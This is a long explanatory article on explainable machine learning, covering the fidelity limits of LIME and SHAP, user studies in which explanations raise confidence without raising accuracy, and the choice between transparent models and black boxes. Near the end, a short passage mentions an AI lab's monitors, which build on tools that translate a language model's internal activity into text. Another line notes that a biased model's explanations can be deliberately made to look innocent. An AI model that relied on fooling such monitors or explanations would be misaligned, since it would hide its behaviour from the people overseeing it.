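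All these figures measure fidelity, and a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still produce a false explanation. Suppose the café's model adds 30 euros per degree. Two hinge functions can reproduce it exactly:

30 × max(0, temperature) − 30 × max(0, −temperature)

HF-LIME scores a feature by combining the coefficients of its hinge functions. If it adds them, the score for temperature is 30 − 30 = 0, which implies that temperature doesn't matter, even though the surrogate makes no errors. A better rule for combining the coefficients would fix this case, but you couldn't detect the problem by measuring fidelity.

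Fidelity also can't show which feature the model uses when two features always match, such as years in a job and years at an address. LIME can separate the two because it samples features independently and can produce an input with ten years in a job and one at an address. Some fixes avoid impossible inputs by preserving such relationships between features, but this also removes the evidence about which feature the model uses.

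To look for this gap, Carmichael and Scheirer compared how accurately each method predicted with how faithful its contributions were, using the sum of the contributions as the prediction. The rank correlation between the two was 1.0 for the neural networks on COMPAS but 0.2 for the curves on FICO. These figures are rough because there were at most five methods to rank. Patel found that switching on LIME's own bins raised its typical R² from 0.545 to 0.623. LIME fitted the forest better because it was describing quarters of the data instead of the features themselves.

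*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026) tests explanation methods only on predictive accuracy, by building a new predictor from each method's explanations and comparing it with the original model. Of the four methods tested, SHAP ranked first and LIME last, with a difference of 0.258 in R². SHAP also ranked first in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, but the 2026 test probably favors SHAP because SHAP's scores are designed to add up to the model's prediction.

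Neither repair has a published score against known contributions in these experiments. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured fidelity only on neural networks, where the features' true contributions are unknown. Shrestha and colleagues included Gaussian naive Bayes among their models, so they could have calculated each feature's true contribution, as Rahnama and colleagues had done two years earlier, and compared it with HF-LIME's score.

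## How explanations create a false sense of understanding

A wrong explanation does harm only if somebody believes it, and the lung-cancer chart shows how easily that can happen. The chart is plausible because most people would expect to see passive smoking and fatigue on it. It has no error estimate, and the researchers published no comparison between it and the three training rows that decided the prediction. A correct chart could have looked exactly the same, so a patient could not tell that this one was wrong.

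### How an error goes unnoticed

In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) interviewed six people who had never used explanation software, three of whom knew some machine learning. Each looked at a LIME chart for a model that predicts whether it will rain in Australia the next day. All six had trouble with the bars. For example, the bar for afternoon humidity counted 0.31 towards rain, although the model gave rain a probability of only 0.21. The participants rated how well they could interpret the chart at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. After a short lesson and a second chart, the average rose to 7.7.

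The higher rating doesn't show that they understood the model. Before the lesson, only one of the six could say why the model had made its prediction, and the answer Dieber and Kirrane marked as correct was that the numbers in the bar chart determine the classification. LIME actually fits its bars to predictions the model has already made, so the interviewers accepted the kind of mistake that such charts encourage.

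The lesson also covered R², which measures how well LIME's surrogate fits the model. Four of the six people then noticed that R² was low and doubted the result. Six people are too few to prove much, but this suggests that readers will use an error estimate if they get one.

A single average for the whole model might not be enough, though. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model for 95 per cent of 900 men and 60 per cent of 100 women. The lender could truthfully report 91.5 per cent agreement, and a woman reading her explanation would not know how unreliable it was. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in data on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending, and found that fidelity was up to 21 per cent lower for disadvantaged groups than on average.

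People who build models often don't check explanations either. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Ease of use influenced the choice of method for 18, and rigorous research for only 10. The most common check, which 15 people used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This tests plausibility, so a wrong explanation would pass if it matched what the experts already believed.

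### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether explanation tools help data scientists find faults. They took census data on income and changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age. This imitates the common mistake of filling in missing values with the average. Models trained on these data predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

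Kaur and colleagues had eleven data scientists at a large technology company explore a dataset and a model. Six used an additive model and its own curves, and five used SHAP on a large set of decision trees. When asked how age was related to income, only four of the eleven showed any suspicion. One saw the peak at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

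That person was looking at the additive model's curve, which described the model correctly. The fault was in the data, and the chart made it easy to see, but the person took the chart as a reason to accept the peak instead of investigating it. A faithful explanation can therefore also give a false sense of understanding if people treat a description of the model as evidence that the model is right.

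The exercise included six problems of this kind, and the participants found 2.5 of them on average. They nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely than the others to mention a suspicion about the model or the data, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it favourably for deployment.

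Few participants knew what the charts showed. For the chart that explained a single prediction, 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the scores on its axis meant, and 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all. Many of these people mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

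The additive model did somewhat better than SHAP. Its users answered more questions correctly, with less mental effort, and the rearranged charts made them more sceptical. However, the two groups saw different models, so the type of explanation may not account for the whole difference.

### Newer experiments

Most experiments from 2026 found that explanations affect people's confidence and reliance more than their accuracy. In the most realistic one, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with the help of a model's risk score. Some cases also came with a bar chart based on one of eight versions of SHAP, while others had no explanation. Over 3,735 reviews, none of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made people more confident.

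Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The added confidence doesn't prove harm, since the analysts may have been underconfident before. But a company that judged the charts by asking its analysts how they felt would conclude that the charts worked. Some cases used a logistic regression, so the analysts could have seen the model's weights instead, but the study didn't test that.

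*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations in ordinary prose. Over about 6,400 decisions, people followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when it came alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. This suggests that they also followed more incorrect predictions. The most persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

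Both results are consistent with a larger 2021 study summarised in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). More than 1,500 people took part, and explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong.

Unlike these experiments, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how correct the explanations were, in a study of 200 people. Each person saw graphs of a measurement over time, with a highlighted region that supposedly showed what a simulated AI had used to choose between two labels. The highlighted region overlapped with the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the participants tried to predict the AI's choice for 20 new graphs.

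People did worse when the explanations overlapped with the correct ones by 70 or 55 per cent than when they overlapped by 100 per cent. The result for 85 per cent was inconclusive. Wrong explanations therefore damaged people's understanding, at least when the errors were large enough. Even with perfect explanations, only some people predicted much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

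Most worryingly, people who rated their understanding of the AI higher were reliably better at predicting it only in the group that saw fully correct explanations. Outside an experiment, users rarely know whether the explanations they see are correct.

Users sometimes notice that an explanation is inadequate. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 36 of 46 people who had worked with LIME or SHAP said the information was not enough to judge a new case.

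The other information available to people may also matter. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked facts with an AI's help and could open the documents it had used. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while the others tended to use the documents. The explanations may not have caused the reliance, since people who already trust the AI may prefer explanations. But documents give a doubtful user something to check, as the neighbours in a k-NN classifier do.

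Laboratory studies may also make explanations look easier to understand than they are, because researchers can exclude people who fail a comprehension test and employers usually can't. *CoAX* (2026), an experiment on feature attributions, recruited 335 people and excluded another 165, a third of the total, who had failed a simple test.

### Do people understand readable models?

Transparent models deserve the same scrutiny. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which members of the public estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. In the main comparison, the model used two or eight features, and people saw either its weights as well as its predictions or only its predictions. Everybody saw the same flats and predictions, so only the presentation of the model could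 make a difference.

Seeing the weights of the two-feature model helped people predict its output. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, which is simple enough to estimate in one's head. But seeing all eight weights of the eight-feature model made people worse at predicting its output than any other group.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people could catch the model's mistakes. The two extra bathrooms raised the model's prediction by $700,000, far too much for a one-bedroom flat. Anyone who could see the model's weights could have worked this out, but in the first experiment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the excessive price than people who didn't.

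| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on catching the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | worse |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to typical American levels | worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | people made their own estimate before seeing the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | half the people got a warning about unusual flats | worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

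Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the flat itself. They also considered whether the order of tasks in the first two experiments played a role. People had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, so those who understood the model best had just written down a figure that was too high. This may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing. The warning then removed the effect, which supports the idea that people had overlooked the extra bathrooms.

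For ordinary flats, seeing the two-feature model's weights made people no more willing to follow its predictions than seeing only the eight-feature model's output. On average, people would have done better by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

These results are a serious objection to the idea that a readable model protects its users from mistakes. But they don't support adding LIME or SHAP, because the participants who couldn't see the weights received no explanation. The participants were members of the public pricing a dozen flats, and trained valuers might behave differently.

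The experiments also contain some evidence in favour of transparency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the model's weights, which showed how much it added for each bathroom, to find flats it would misprice. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Readable weights helped people who were looking for mistakes before the model was in use, even though they hindered people who were focused on other tasks. As simple remedies, the researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimates first, and hiding the weights until someone requests them.

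### When two explainers disagree

A user who doubts an explanation may run a second method to check it. The two methods often disagree, as LIME and SHAP did about the two-year-old boy on the Titanic.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) proposes several ways to measure such conflicts. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position, and *sign agreement* counts only shared features with the same sign. LIME's top two features for the boy were sex and age, and SHAP's were age and class, so feature agreement is 0.5. Rank agreement and sign agreement are both 0 because age has a different position and the opposite sign on the two lists.

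They compared LIME, SHAP and four methods based on a model's slopes, using data on reoffending, credit, news and photographs. The amount of disagreement varied widely:

- For a neural network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- For a neural network trained on the reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some of the defendants.
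- For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Feature agreement looked better than the other measures on the reoffending data partly because it could not fall below 0.6. The data have seven features and the comparison used the top five, so any two lists must share at least three, even if the methods choose features at random.

Two methods can disagree and both be right, as with the lender's logistic regression. Two of the methods that consistently disagreed were the slope and the slope multiplied by the feature's value. A user who sees only two bar charts is unlikely to know that both can be right.

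Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction conflict. In a separate study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for the reoffending model and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. About another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, which again rewards plausibility.

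The paper's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for settling disagreements or no way of settling them, but it comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues four years later gives a similar impression.

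*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explainers agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is right. In the swimming-pool example, SHAP credits only the weekend for the member's price, although members pay the same every day. LIME, with its default settings, gives the weekend about +3.1 and membership about +1.1. Both methods would mislead the member into thinking that the weekend is the main reason for the price.

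Galinkin (2022) warns in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that people can also deliberately make a biased model's explanations look innocent.

### When explanations help

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 practitioners who responded said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. They may well be right, although people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues were also confident about charts that they misread.

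Experiments that measured decisions provide better evidence. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation based on a definition of fairness. The explanations made the decisions fairer. The sample is small, and the explanations were designed for one purpose, so the result doesn't apply to a general bar chart from LIME or SHAP. But it does show that an explanation can improve a decision when its designers know what the decision-maker needs to find out.

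Galinkin describes another experiment, in which people edited hotel reviews to make a neural network less sure of its classification. LIME's explanations gave them no additional help. A linear model that imitated the network's predictions did help, because people could use its weights to choose which words to change. The linear model was also a post-hoc explanation, but it described the network's behaviour across many reviews instead of one at a time.

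Explanations can also expose faulty models. Four of the eleven data scientists questioned the peak at age 38, and one person in the later survey asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Kaur and colleagues found that people who used the charts as a reason to investigate further tended to argue against deploying the model.

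## Choosing between a transparent model and a black box with explanations

A developer can avoid misleading explanations by using a model that people can read. Rudin argued in 2018 that this should be the rule for high-stakes decisions such as parole and medical treatment. She reasoned that if an explanation always matched a black box, nobody would need the black box, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. On structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning), a transparent model is usually about as accurate as a black box. Developers should therefore use the transparent model for high-stakes decisions, where wrong explanations are unacceptable.

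The argument was stronger in 2018 than it is now, mainly because black boxes for tables have improved.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin uses "explanation" for a separate model that should reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. Her argument against relying on such surrogates is hard to dispute. If the surrogate and the black box return different outputs for an applicant, the surrogate is wrong about what the black box does in that case. If they never differ, the company could use the surrogate instead of the black box.

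But an explanation can also be true of one prediction and leave out the rest of the model. "Members pay 10 euros on any day" fully explains a member's price at the swimming pool, although nobody could work out a non-member's price from it. The sufficient reasons for k-NN and decision trees are statements of this kind. Some black boxes also allow exact calculations. *Boosted trees*, for example, add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that a method called Tree-SHAP computes their SHAP values exactly. Those values match the model, though a reader may still misunderstand what they measure, as the pool member did.

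Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. This goes a little too far, because a lender can run both models on every applicant and withhold the explanation whenever they disagree. The problem is harder when the two agree, because the surrogate may reach the same output from different features, like the rule based on race.

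Rudin suggests calling post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". For example, a lender could tell an applicant "our model refuses most people with your payment history" instead of "our model refused you because of your payment history". The first claim is weaker, and the lender could defend it by counting how many applicants with that history the model refused.

An explanation can also be accurate but useless. Rudin shows two heat maps of the areas a neural network used in the same photograph of a dog. One is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute", but they look essentially the same.

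### How much accuracy a transparent model costs

Rudin's evidence on accuracy includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. Rudin also reports that COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs, predicts reoffending no better than three rules about age and past crimes.

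*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides much broader evidence. It examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. Its public leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91 per cent of datasets, and a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points.

*Tabular foundation models* now have the highest ratings. Developers train these neural networks in advance, mostly on artificial tables. The network then takes a user's whole training table and a new case as input and predicts the new case's label without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that researchers still understand very little about how such networks compute their predictions.

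Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) published ratings for 99 methods in *TabAbax* at the end of October. The table shows a leading foundation model, a popular program for boosted trees, and two transparent models. All except the foundation model were tuned and averaged over several versions.

| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
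| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (additive model) | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

In classification, the additive model is fairly close to boosted trees. Going by their ratings, CatBoost would do better on about 64 per cent of datasets. In regression, where models predict amounts, CatBoost would do better on 89 per cent. Kumo-Tabular would beat the additive model on 97 per cent of classification datasets and nearly every regression dataset. The k-NN classifier is rated 993 with the same tuning and averaging, and only 631 with default settings.

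Rudin's claim has therefore held up better against the black boxes of 2018 than against today's. The tuned additive model still rates above random forests and above default-settings XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. But the best foundation models are far ahead and still improving. By November, a newer version of one called LimiX-2 led 109 entries with about 2,000 points, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

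Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins but not by how much, so a method that makes 99 errors where another makes 100 could win every time. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar gap on 49 classification datasets, where the foundation model TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost 0.828.

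Which model scores higher depends on the dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared a newer version of TabPFN with XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN scored higher on heart disease (0.901 to 0.885) but lower on two collections of intensive-care records (0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792).

Transparent models sometimes score as well as black boxes. Liyanage and Thayasivam quote a benchmark on heart disease in which the additive model scored 0.898, logistic regression 0.895, a random forest 0.890 and XGBoost 0.851. These figures come from the documentation of the additive model's software, so they may favor the model. When Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the additive model themselves, it scored 0.887. That is 0.011 lower than in the benchmark, a larger gap than the model's 0.003 lead over logistic regression.

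*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tried to predict which transparent method would do best on a dataset from properties such as its size and how close its patterns are to straight lines. This worked for regression but not for classification. A developer who wants to know how much worse a transparent model would do than a black box on a particular classification task therefore has to measure the difference.

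Rudin could fairly reply that leaderboards use fixed data, so they leave out the improvements people make after reading a model, and that in New York these improvements mattered more than the choice of algorithm. But a team could also use a transparent model to find and correct errors in the data, then train a black box on the corrected data. The team would keep the improvement from reading the transparent model and might also gain the black box's extra accuracy.

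Foundation models may also help narrow the gap between transparent models and black boxes. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to decide which pairs of features an additive model should include. Miftachov and colleagues made a foundation model predict by a weighted vote among training records and let users adjust how many records effectively take part. Fewer records are easier to inspect but may reduce accuracy.

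### What high stakes demand

High stakes increase the harm from both wrong explanations and wrong predictions. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have cancer. A black box finds 180 of them and an additive model finds 174. Doctors who can read the additive model may catch some of its mistakes, but nobody knows in advance whether they would find six of the cancers it missed. The hospital has to weigh the harm from misleading explanations against the harm from missed cancers, and high stakes alone don't determine which model it should choose.

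Rudin argues that this choice rarely arises. In 2018, Rudin accepted that some high-stakes application might need a black box, but had not found one in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. The newer results on tabular data make such cases more likely, at least where a difference of two or three percentage points in performance matters.

Explanations matter most to people who want to challenge a decision. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that LIME and SHAP can't support an appeal, because the person would be challenging an approximation instead of the model. That objection doesn't apply to exact SHAP values, which are facts about the model's outputs. But exact values can still mislead an appeal. If SHAP reported a weekend surcharge for a pool member, the member would be contesting a charge that members never pay.

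Rudin also has reasons for preferring transparent models that would remain even if every explanation were correct. Judges are expected to combine the COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current crime, which the score leaves out, and some of them may not know that it does. A visible formula would make the omission obvious. Typing errors are another problem. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the 130 inputs, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. (An additive model with 130 features would have just as many typing errors, though a reader would have a better chance of noticing one.)

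### Uses for imperfect explanations

Inaccurate accounts can be useful, as they often are in science. The ideal gas law predicts pressure well in many conditions, even though it treats molecules as points and leaves out the attraction between them.

Suppose a neural network predicts which proteins a drug will bind to, and an explanation correctly shows that the network relies on a certain region of the protein. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that this can't establish that the region causes binding, even if the network never makes a mistake. Researchers can check the predictions against outcomes and the explanation against the network, but neither check shows how binding works, so the network may rely on something that merely accompanies the cause.

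They accept a more modest use for the explanation, which is to suggest a hypothesis if existing theory supports it or an experiment could test it. Idealised accounts have often done this in science. This is a good reply to anyone who considers imperfect explanations worthless, but it applies better to laboratory research than to bank lending. A biologist will probably find out in the next experiment that a hypothesis is wrong, whereas a loan applicant has no such test for an explanation and may spend a year improving the wrong thing.

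Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommend using transparent models and explanations together. They agree with Rudin that life-altering decisions call for highly transparent models. Their example is a decision tree with Shapley values, which lets practitioners see the whole tree and how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

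For black boxes, Hall and colleagues recommend checking surrogates against explanations that come directly from the trained model. They tried this with boosted trees and artificial data for which they knew the true rule. In a surrogate tree, certain features appeared to interact when one of them was between about −1 and 1. They then plotted the boosted trees' outputs for individual cases while varying that feature, and the curves diverged over the same range. The agreement was good evidence because the curves did not depend on the surrogate.

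In another example, boosted trees predicted whether credit-card customers would default. Shapley values showed that the model relied heavily on the most recent repayment. The model's errors showed that this reliance was excessive, since it often failed to predict default by customers whose latest payment had been on time. The Shapley values alone could not have shown this, because heavy reliance on a feature may be sensible.

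Hall and colleagues make a good case for combining methods, but Shapley values are not always the best addition to a decision tree, because they can give a score of zero to the only feature that mattered. A list of the conditions that were enough for the decision is also exact, and it can't omit that feature. Shapley values are more useful when somebody needs a ranking, such as a lender who has to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan.

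### Language models

A lender with a table of applicant data can choose between a transparent model and a black box. Leonelli argues that this choice no longer exists for many uses of large language models (LLMs): "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree."

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that was designed to be more readable from the start. Like other language models, it converts text into long lists of numbers and uses them to score candidate words. Before scoring, however, it expresses each list as a sum of named concepts and an unnamed remainder. Each concept then adds an exact amount to each word's score, much as a feature does in a linear model. Users can see which concepts raised a word's score, and can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output.

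To build Steerling-8B, the team first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The concept module makes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of similar-sized open models on benchmarks, though those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

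That comparison can't separate the loss in performance caused by the concepts from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained series of smaller models with and without concepts, using amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold. They report that the concepts caused a small loss in performance that stayed constant with scale, and that larger models relied more on the named concepts.

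Steerling-8B is still less transparent than a taxi tariff. A person can check how the concepts add up to a word's score, but a neural network with billions of parameters determines how strongly each concept is present. A k-NN classifier on learned embeddings has the same limit, because its last step is readable but nobody can follow the long computation that produces the embeddings.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys five ways of building transparent language models and finds a drawback in each. For example, a model that must pass all information through named concepts may lose whatever those concepts don't cover. Developers can add an unnamed channel to recover the lost performance, but part of the computation then bypasses the concepts.

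Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts and a Bayesian network to make the decision. In a benefits office, the language model would extract facts such as income and residence from a claimant's documents. The network, which experts would specify, would then compute eligibility, and the claimant could challenge a particular link in it. This is only a proposal so far, and Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has solved the step from text to facts. If the language model extracted the wrong income, the decision could rest on that error even though the network's reasoning was readable.

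Anthropic's interpretability team studies language models after training. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult to obtain, while translating a model's internal activity into text had gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on such translation tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An imperfect explanation is easier to justify in a monitor than in a refusal letter, because a person can investigate an alarm before acting on it.

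### A procedure

For a model that makes predictions from a table, a developer can work through these steps:

1. Write down who will ask about the predictions, what they will ask, and whether the law entitles them to reasons.
2. Fit a transparent model and the best available black box, and compare them on data that neither has seen.
3. If the loss of accuracy is acceptable, use the transparent model and read its predictions directly.
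4. If a prediction is too long to read, compute an exact explanation, such as the features that are enough to fix it.
5. If the black box stays, try the explainer on a transparent model first. Then repeat each explanation with different random seeds, bins and bandwidths.
6. Report the fidelity next to the explanation, and drop any part of it that changes between runs.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and small trees, then moving to additive models and finally to black boxes. The developer can then see how much accuracy each increase in complexity adds.

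### A clinic compares its models

Suppose a heart clinic has records of 2,000 patients with chest pain. Each record has eight measurements, and later scans showed that 400 of the patients had narrowed arteries. The clinic can afford to scan 30 per cent of its new patients and wants a model to choose which ones. It considers k-NN with k = 5, an additive model without pair terms, and boosted trees.

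The clinic begins with the questions people will ask about the model. Doctors will ask why it selected a patient and whether somebody might have mistyped a measurement. The director will ask how many ill patients it misses. Patients will ask why they did or didn't get a scan, and what they could do to lower their risk.

None of the three models can answer the patients' question about lowering their risk. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) explains that even a transparent model only describes how measurements are associated with outcomes. Suppose weight and blood pressure are both among the eight. A patient who loses weight will probably also have lower blood pressure, but somebody who changes only the weight in the additive model will miss the effect of that drop in blood pressure. Zapata Gonzalez proposes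 drawing a diagram of causes and fitting a readable model for each link, so that a change in weight also changes the predicted blood pressure. The clinic isn't confident that it can draw the whole diagram correctly, so it leaves this question to its doctors.

An organization choosing a model also asks a lawyer about its legal duties, because the rules vary and even researchers read them differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes European law as requiring a right to explanation for high-risk automated systems. Leonelli cites an objection that such rights, as data protection rules usually frame them, are weak because the explanation doesn't have to match the model. Hall and colleagues point out that the United States requires notices giving reasons for many credit, employment and insurance decisions.

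Next, the clinic divides its patients into ten groups and has each model score every group after training on the other nine. It also includes a tabular foundation model to see how much accuracy is available. Each model selects the 600 patients with the highest scores:

| Model | Ill patients found (of 400) | Found, but missed by the additive model | Missed, but found by the additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
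| k-NN | 316 | 16 | 44 |
| Additive model | 344 | – | – |
| Boosted trees | 350 | 20 | 14 |
| Foundation model | 354 | 26 | 16 |

The last two columns help show which differences could be due to chance. The additive model and k-NN disagree about 60 ill patients. If they were equally good, the difference between them would typically be about √60, or 8 patients. The actual difference is 28, so k-NN is almost certainly worse.

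The additive model and the boosted trees give different results for 34 ill patients, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 6, which is what the clinic found. The boosted trees could still be better. If the clinic allows for twice the typical difference, they might find up to 18 more patients in 400, and the foundation model, by the same calculation, up to 23 more. The clinic should decide before the test how large a loss it would accept, because people tend to find reasons for the model they already like.

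Suppose the clinic accepts the risk and chooses the additive model. The k-NN classifier would have been easy to read, with five neighbours and forty numbers per prediction, but it would have missed 28 more of the ill patients. The clinic can still show doctors the five most similar past patients, as long as it makes clear that they did not influence the prediction.

### Reading one patient's result

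The additive model starts from a baseline of −1.4 in log-odds and selects patients whose total is above −1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 25 per cent. One patient has these results:

| Measurement | Height on its curve | Lowest point of the curve | Most the total could fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.9 | −1.0 | 1.9 |
| Blood pressure | +0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Cholesterol | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
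| Other five together | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.7 |

The patient's total is +0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 60 per cent. A doctor can read this from the curves without LIME or SHAP. If a nurse had typed a blood pressure of 160 instead of 106, the doctor could also see that the suspicious value had raised the total.

Eight numbers may still be more than the patient wants to hear, but the doctor can find a shorter, exact reason with a few additions. The total is 1.5 above the cut-off. Cholesterol and the other five measurements could lower it by at most 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so the patient would get a scan whatever those six results were. If blood pressure could vary as well, the total could fall by 2.5, and the scan would no longer be certain. Nor would it be certain if age, instead of blood pressure, could vary along with those six. The doctor can therefore tell the patient, "Your age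 and blood pressure were enough for us to offer you a scan."

This calculation works for any additive model without pair terms. To find the shortest reason, a program sets measurements aside, starting with the one that could lower the total least, as long as the prediction cannot change. A k-NN classifier would need the harder searches that Barceló and colleagues analysed.

### If the black box stays

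Suppose the boosted trees had found 380 of the 400 ill patients. The additive model would miss 36 more than the trees, and the clinic might reasonably decide that readability wasn't worth the extra missed cases. Its doctors would still want to know why the trees selected a patient.

The simplest approach is to change an input and run the model again. For example, a doctor can change the patient's blood pressure from 160 to 130 and see whether the model still recommends a scan. The result is exact for that change, although some changes describe patients who could not exist. Tree-SHAP is also exact and doesn't vary with the random seed, but doctors need to know that it measures differences from an average prediction.

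If the clinic wants to use LIME, it should first try it on the additive model it has already fitted. It could run LIME for 100 patients and check whether the longest bar belongs to the measurement whose curve is highest at that patient's value. If this happens for only 70 of them, LIME gives the wrong main reason for 30 patients even on a simple model, and the clinic should not use it on the boosted trees. A good result would be less conclusive, because boosted trees can contain interactions that the additive model lacks. A small decision tree can also contain interactions, so it would be a useful second test.

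If LIME does well enough, the clinic can run it on the boosted trees with several settings. The results for one patient might look like this:

| Setting | Blood pressure | Cholesterol | Fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | +0.12 | +0.05 | 0.31 |
| Default, different random seed | +0.11 | +0.06 | 0.30 |
| Ten bins instead of four | +0.13 | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| Half the bandwidth | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.42 |

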